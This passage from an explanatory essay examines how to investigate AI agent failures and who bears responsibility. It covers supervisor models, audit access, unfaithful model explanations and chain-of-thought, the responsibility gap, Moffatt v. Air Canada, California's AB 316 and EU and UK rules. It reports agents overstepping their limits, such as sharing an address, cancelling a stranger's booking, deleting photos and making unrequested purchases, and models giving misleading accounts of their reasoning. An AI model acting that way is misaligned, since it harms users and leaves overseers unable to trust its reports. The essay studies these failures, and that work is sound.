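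A model that explains failures well may not be good at preventing them. Canale and Soulis also had models watch runs in progress and decide whether to replace an action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished failures but the weakest of five live supervisors. On the same failed runs, it scored 14.5 points lower as a supervisor than at diagnosis. A live supervisor has to detect the danger itself, whereas diagnosis starts from a run already known to have failed. A shop that uses a model to investigate failures should test it separately before using it as a guardrail.

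### What fuller access adds

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access to an AI system:

| Access | What an investigator can use | What a shop can usually obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | All of it, through the supplier's interface |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of words | Only from some suppliers |
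| White-box | Weights, internal activity and the ability to retrain the model | Only with a model whose weights are public |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, methods, documentation and the developer's own tests | What the supplier publishes |

Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the model services they could reach through OpenRouter, which connects users to many suppliers, returned word probabilities. These probabilities can help show that a model has changed or how close it came to choosing a different word, but they don't show why an agent issued a refund.

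Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can find failures but are unreliable for explaining them or ruling out others. An investigator with white-box access can look for information inside the model. To find out whether the refund agent favours annoyed customers, for example, she could check whether a classifier can detect annoyance from the model's internal activity. If it can't, that is evidence that the model doesn't use annoyance in its decisions. If it can, she still has to alter that activity and see whether refunds change. Hua and colleagues made a model behave in tests as it did with real users by adjusting its internal activity in this way.

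Outside-the-box access could reveal the cause of a habit, such as training data that rewarded generous answers to complaints. The supplier could then correct that cause instead of leaving each shop to rewrite its policy.

Fuller access doesn't guarantee a complete explanation. In 2024, Casper and colleagues described thorough analysis of large models as an open problem. Researchers have since altered particular internal patterns, but *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that it is unclear how its results from such changes apply under natural conditions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box tests, because these show how the actual system behaves. A shop that wants white-box access can run an open model on its own computers, which also prevents a supplier from changing the model without notice.

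### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

A review after the keyboard sale revealed the seller's standing permission, which Muse had not mentioned in its apology. The Indian newspaper Mint had noted that finding out why Muse shared the address would require a log or an explanation from Meta.

When asked why it acted, an agent reads the conversation and writes an answer, which may draw on little more than an outsider could learn from the same transcript. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models lack access to the processes that produce their outputs and may give coherent but misleading reasons. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes more mixed evidence. In one experiment it cites, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than another model trained on the same behaviour, which suggests some self-knowledge. The survey adds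 that people also give confident but false reasons for their choices, as Nisbett and Wilson showed in 1977.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanations help predict its behavior. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had them explain their answers. Other models tried to predict each model's answer to a similar question, with and without the explanation. Explanations closed 11% to 37% of the gap between the predictors' accuracy without them and a perfect score, and a model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models.

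But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose to stay on course and explained that it avoided active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The questions had two possible answers and involved no tools, so these rates may not apply to agents.

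The reasoning a model writes before it acts can be incomplete too. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that this reasoning sometimes didn't match how models reached their answers, even when the prompts weren't designed to mislead them. Models trained to reason at length did better but were not entirely reliable. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews research showing that models can leave out factors that influenced them.

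An agent's explanation is still useful as a hypothesis to test. If the refund agent writes that it wanted to help an annoyed customer, the investigator can check that against the replays, where the agent still paid for the frother 13 times out of 50 without the signs of annoyance.

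## Whether an opaque model excuses a failure

When nobody can explain why a model made a mistake, the business that deployed it may claim nobody is to blame. Suppose a shop's agent tells a customer she has 60 days to return a grinder. She sends it back after 45 days, and a clerk refuses the refund because the policy allows only 30. When she complains, the shop answers that no one understands the model's inner workings, so it couldn't have known the agent would write that.

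Her complaint raises more than the question of blame, and the answers can differ.

| Question | What decides it |
|---|---|
| Is the shop morally to blame? | Whether it took less care than it should have |
| Is it legally liable? | Whether a particular law lets a court or regulator make it pay, which may or may not require fault |
| Does it owe her compensation? | Whether she or the shop should bear the loss, even if nobody did anything wrong |

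For example, if a freak gust tears down a securely attached shop sign, which dents a parked car, few people would blame the shop, but many would expect it to pay for the repair.

### The argument from opacity

The shop's excuse can be written as a short argument:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she could have foreseen it and prevented it.
2. Nobody can foresee what an opaque model will do.
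3. Therefore, nobody is to blame for the harm an opaque model does.

The argument depends on two meanings of "foresee". Blame doesn't require predicting the exact mistake. A café owner who leaves a wet floor unmarked can expect somebody to slip, even though she can't know who or when. Similarly, nobody could have predicted that the agent would write "60 days" to this customer on this occasion, but the shop could foresee this kind of mistake because language models are known to misstate policies. It could even have run tests to estimate how often its agent would do so.

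Some failures are hard to foresee. A developer might not have imagined that an agent would cancel a stranger's gym booking to answer a question about a waiting list. Once the press has reported such a case, other developers can test for it, so a repeat is harder to excuse.

The shop can also prevent failures without understanding the model. For example, code can calculate each customer's return deadline and send it in a fixed sentence, so the model doesn't have to state it. Where code can't enforce a rule, the shop can use a model-based check, ask a clerk or keep the agent off the task.

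The shop also chose to release the agent. A driver who sets off with a frosted windscreen may be unable to see the cyclist she hits, but she could have cleared the glass first. Philosophers call this reasoning tracing, because it traces blame back from when someone lacked knowledge or control to an earlier choice. The shop knew before the release that the model was opaque, which was a reason to give the agent fewer powers.

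Tracing doesn't make every deployer blameworthy, since taking a risk can be reasonable, as it is when someone drives with a clean windscreen. Whether the release was careless depends on the likely harm, the benefits, the available precautions and the alternatives. If the shop's clerks gave customers the wrong deadline twice as often as the agent did, using the agent might be the more careful choice.

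### The strongest case for the excuse

The excuse is most convincing when no reasonable test would have revealed the failure and no available check would have stopped it. Suppose the shop has run 6,000 different test conversations without a serious error. It limits the agent's tools, compares factual claims with its records and has a second model read each reply as a whole. A customer then describes a fault in unusual terms. The agent replies with several accurate sentences, but their order leads her to believe her warranty doesn't cover the motor. Both checks pass the reply, and she pays $30 for a repair the shop would have done for free.

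A shop that tested its agent with reasonable care can be excused when the agent fails, but it has to be able to produce a record of that care. Blaming such a shop seems unfair partly because the model is opaque, and engineers might have found the fault in advance if they could have read the model like ordinary code. Opacity alone is not enough, though, because nobody would accept that excuse from a shop that used an equally opaque model without testing it.

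Even the careful shop can't claim that it never expected such a failure. By the rule of three, 6,000 clean runs are consistent with five serious errors in 10,000 conversations. The shop knew this and released the agent because it judged the remaining risk acceptable. That judgment may have been sound, but the shop gains from the agent every day while the customer bears the cost of the rare error. This is a good reason to repay her $30 without admitting blame. If the shop then doesn't fix the fault and another customer pays for a repair, it can no longer use the model's opacity as an excuse.

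### Matthias and the responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) made the best-known philosophical case for the excuse in *The responsibility gap*, arguing that learning machines cause some harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

His argument starts from the principle that responsibility requires control. To be responsible, a person must know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating instructions determine who has control. Someone who burns down her house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because normal use gave her no reason to expect an explosion.

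Matthias thought that a learning machine fits neither case. In one of his examples, a lift learns from the traffic in an office building to shorten waiting times. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The more a machine learns in use, Matthias argued, the more control passes from its programmer to the machine and its surroundings. Society must then either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

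The lift's manufacturer had more control than the example suggests. A simple timer could send a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes, whatever the system has learned. Matthias expected the reply that makers can predict errors statistically. He answered that a statistic doesn't guarantee that a machine won't make errors, so it can't help decide who is responsible. He is right that an error rate can't identify the executive who will be left waiting, but a manufacturer that expects some people to wait too long has a reason to install the timer.

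Matthias's argument also applies less well to the refund agent than to the lift, which keeps learning after any test. A deployed language model's weights usually stay fixed, so the shop can test the same model that its customers will use. An agent that remembers past sessions, or whose supplier changes the model without notice, is more like the lift. Matthias also argued that society can't do without learning machines, because simpler ones can't explore planets or diagnose illness in places without specialists. But shops don't need learning machines for refunds, which clerks handled long before AI agents existed.

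### Replies to the responsibility gap

One reply traces responsibility back to the decision to sell or use the machine. Matthias conceded in a footnote that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without an adequate warning, but he called this a different point. His critics can answer that this point is the one that matters, because a person still had a choice at the time of the sale. But tracing doesn't close the gap completely, because in the warranty case the decision to release the agent was reasonable, so there is no earlier wrong to trace the harm back to.

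Philosophers have also divided the gap by kind of responsibility: deserving blame, owing the injured person an explanation, having to answer to the public, and having a duty to prevent the next failure. Matthias's argument mainly concerns blame. Even if nobody deserves blame for the misleading warranty advice, the shop can still correct the fault, give a regulator its test records and tell the customer what happened, though an opaque model makes that explanation less complete.

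A third reply is that using an agent is like delegating authority. The agent has the right to issue refunds only because the shop gave it permission, so the shop takes responsibility for the results before the agent acts. This reply works well for compensation, because a business can agree in advance to cover losses it didn't cause through carelessness. It works less well for blame, because agreeing to pay doesn't by itself make a person deserve blame.

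The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to work out who was responsible when it fails. That difficulty doesn't show that nobody was responsible.

### Which kind of opacity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning. Companies keep systems secret, most people lack the expertise to understand them, and the models themselves work in ways too complex for people to follow. The table applies her distinction to the refund agent.

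| Source of opacity | Example | Who could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The supplier changes the model without telling the shop | The supplier, or a court that orders disclosure |
| Lack of expertise | The shop's manager can't read the refund tool's code | The shop, by hiring or training someone |
| The model's complexity | Nobody can trace how the weights turned a question about returns into "60 days" | Researchers, so far only in part |

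Only the model's complexity is currently beyond everyone's control. A supplier that hides its test results can't use the shop's ignorance as an excuse, because the supplier caused it. Nor can a shop blame the model for what it didn't know if it could have read its agent's tool calls and never did.

The shop is partly choosing this complexity, since it could have printed each customer's return deadline on her receipt without using a model. If it uses a complex model for a simple job, it needs a better reason than convenience for accepting errors it can't explain.

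### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The Civil Resolution Tribunal in Canada considered a company's responsibility for its chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked two flights at full price and applied within days. The airline refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. One of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

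Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which required proof that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website. The phrase about a separate legal entity is Rivers's summary of what the argument implied, though later accounts often present it as the airline's own words.

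The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers answered that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision clearly rejects the idea that a company's software is a separate party. It is weaker authority on whether an opaque model excuses a failure, because Air Canada provided no information about what kind of chatbot it used or how it had tested it. Negligence requires a lack of reasonable care, so a shop with 6,000 error-free test conversations could argue that it had taken reasonable care, which Air Canada never argued. That might not be enough, because Rivers also wrote that the airline was responsible for all the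 information on its site. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts.

### California's law on autonomous AI

A California law, AB 316, rules out one version of this excuse. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, and is now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code.

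The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no case in which a defendant had won with this argument. Legislators wanted the bill to rule the argument out before any defendant won with it. TechNet, a technology industry group that opposed the bill, argued that it would go much further and remove questions of foreseeability and careful design from court cases. It said this could make companies liable without fault. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability.

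Amendments in September 2025 made this explicit. Defendants may still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether someone else was partly at fault. A customer suing the shop for negligence would therefore still have to show that the shop created an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm. The shop couldn't argue that the agent acted by itself, but it could argue that it had tested thoroughly and that nobody had ever reported a failure like this.

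Those two answers may be hard to tell apart. An earlier analysis by the Assembly's Judiciary Committee, quoted by the privacy committee, described the bill as a way to stop defendants from arguing that AI had acted unforeseeably. The final text, however, allows evidence about foreseeability. A defendant could describe the same unexpected output in either way, so courts will have to decide when such evidence amounts to the forbidden defence.

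The law covers people who use AI, so it also applies to customers. If a Californian's agent cancelled a stranger's gym booking, she couldn't defend herself by saying the agent had acted on its own. She could still argue that the gym was at fault for letting anyone cancel a reservation.

### The EU's rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault. It defines products to include software, and its explanatory recitals mention AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

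A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which could be almost impossible if the product is an opaque model. The directive makes this easier by allowing the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible. In some situations, the court also has to presume what she can't prove.

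| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose the required evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
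| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

Disclosure deals with opacity caused by secrecy, and the presumption about excessive difficulty with opacity caused by the model's complexity. Suppose a browser agent deletes a customer's family photos while tidying her online storage. According to the European Union's recitals, she doesn't have to explain how the AI system works, or even how its characteristics make her case hard to prove. The maker can rebut any of the presumptions, for instance by using its logs to show that another program deleted the photos.

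Under other recitals, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes, and a warning can't make a defective product safe. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" would therefore not be enough. The European Union also doesn't let manufacturers reduce their liability because a third party contributed to the damage. If a defect in an agent let an attack succeed, its maker couldn't pay less because an attacker had planted an instruction on a web page.

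One exemption resembles the argument from opacity. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the manufacturer's own engineers knew. The maker of the agent that deleted the photos might argue that no one could have found the cause in its weights. But the customer could argue that the defect was the agent's ability to permanently delete files without asking, which the maker could have discovered by reading the agent's list of tools.

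The directive won't help with most failures on commercial websites, because it covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Financial loss alone doesn't count, so a customer couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of a refused return, an unwanted grocery order or an overpriced speaking slot. It also protects only individuals, so a shop couldn't use it to sue a model's developer over wrong refunds. These claims depend on contracts, negligence and consumer law.

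### Consumer regulators and AI agents

In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that a business is responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaches consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and ordered to compensate customers. *Free agent?*, a summary by the law firm Ashurst, adds that the regulator can impose these fines itself.

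The regulator's guidance uses the example of an agent that processes refunds. Under the guidance, the business should design the agent around customers' legal rights and the terms of their contracts, and have someone with appropriate experience review its conversations regularly. If the agent sometimes ignores an extended returns period, for instance, the business should quickly correct the prompt or workflow. The business can do all of this without knowing how the model works internally.

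The comparison with an employee has limits, because a clerk's mistake may be isolated, while a faulty prompt can mislead thousands of customers before anyone notices. The Competition and Markets Authority advises businesses to act especially quickly when an agent deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable customers. Its guidance is only the regulator's reading of the law, and courts may interpret it differently.

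### Dividing responsibility

Several parties usually contribute to an agent's failure, and each could blame the others. It is fairer to judge each party by what it knew or should have known, and by what it could control.

| Party | What it can know | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model was trained, how it performs in wide testing, which attacks work | Training, published test results, notice of changes |
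| Deployer | The agent's task, the rules it must follow, its results on realistic cases | Tools, limits, checks, approvals, whether to release it |
| Website | How its own server and pages work | Ownership checks, honest prices, clear terms |
| User | What she wants and what she has allowed | Instructions, permissions, budget, saved cards |

The model's developer can't know that a shop has given its agent a tool for changing customers' email addresses, while the shop can't retrain the model to resist a new attack. If the developer knew of the attack and concealed it, much of the blame shifts to the developer, but the shop still has to explain why the tool didn't check who owned the account. The maker of a browser agent is its deployer, so it is responsible for the confirmation steps it has promised.

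A user's share of the responsibility depends on what she could reasonably have understood. The customer who asked Operator to find eggs had no reason to expect a purchase, especially since OpenAI had said the agent would ask first. The keyboard seller gave standing permission to send messages, but it's harder to hold him responsible for the arranged pickup, which the permission screen didn't clearly mention. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) observes that most consumer AI has so far helped people decide and left them to act. As agents start to act too, users control less of what happens, so the companies that design the agents should bear more of the responsibility.

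Finding one party at fault doesn't clear the others. The gym's missing server check doesn't excuse an agent's developer for letting the agent experiment on other people's bookings, and both could be seriously at fault. But the victim should recover her loss only once, however many parties are at fault. Under the EU directive, she can claim the full amount from any liable company, and the companies then settle their shares among themselves. Contracts between the companies can affect those shares but can't take away her claim.

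### Who pays for a wrong purchase

A customer whose agent buys the wrong headphones usually cares more about getting her money back than about who was to blame. If the shop sent exactly what the agent ordered, it has done nothing wrong, and she may have to rely on its returns policy. In the UK, shoppers can usually cancel an online order for goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. They can use that right to undo many of an agent's mistakes, regardless of fault, but it doesn't apply to a hotel booking for a fixed date.

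Card protection is less certain. US federal law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized charges to $50, but a charge is unauthorized only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card. A customer who gave her agent a card to buy headphones gave it some authority, and her bank may argue that this authority extends to buying the wrong pair. If she gives someone access to her debit card, that person's payments generally count as authorized until she tells the bank they no longer are. Lawmakers wrote these rules to cover people who borrow or steal cards, and it isn't clear how they apply to software.

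The rules work best when someone else takes control, as when a thief uses a stolen card number and the customer has authorized nothing. If a planted instruction makes the customer's own agent spend the money, she has authorized the agent but not the purchase. Her bank, the shop and the agent's maker could each argue that another of them should pay.

Companies can decide in advance, by contract, who pays for an agent's mistakes. A retailer's terms might treat everything a customer's agent orders as authorized by the customer, while a card company might promise to refund the agent's mistakes. Neither arrangement determines who was at fault. The refund promise also gives the card company a reason to insist on spending limits and reliable agents, because it will pay for the losses.

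Without such a promise, the customer needs evidence of what she allowed. A signed mandate for one new pair of Larch 3s at up to $150 would show that a refurbished pair was outside her instructions. If she had only typed "get me some good headphones", even a complete log of the agent's actions might not show that it went beyond what she allowed.
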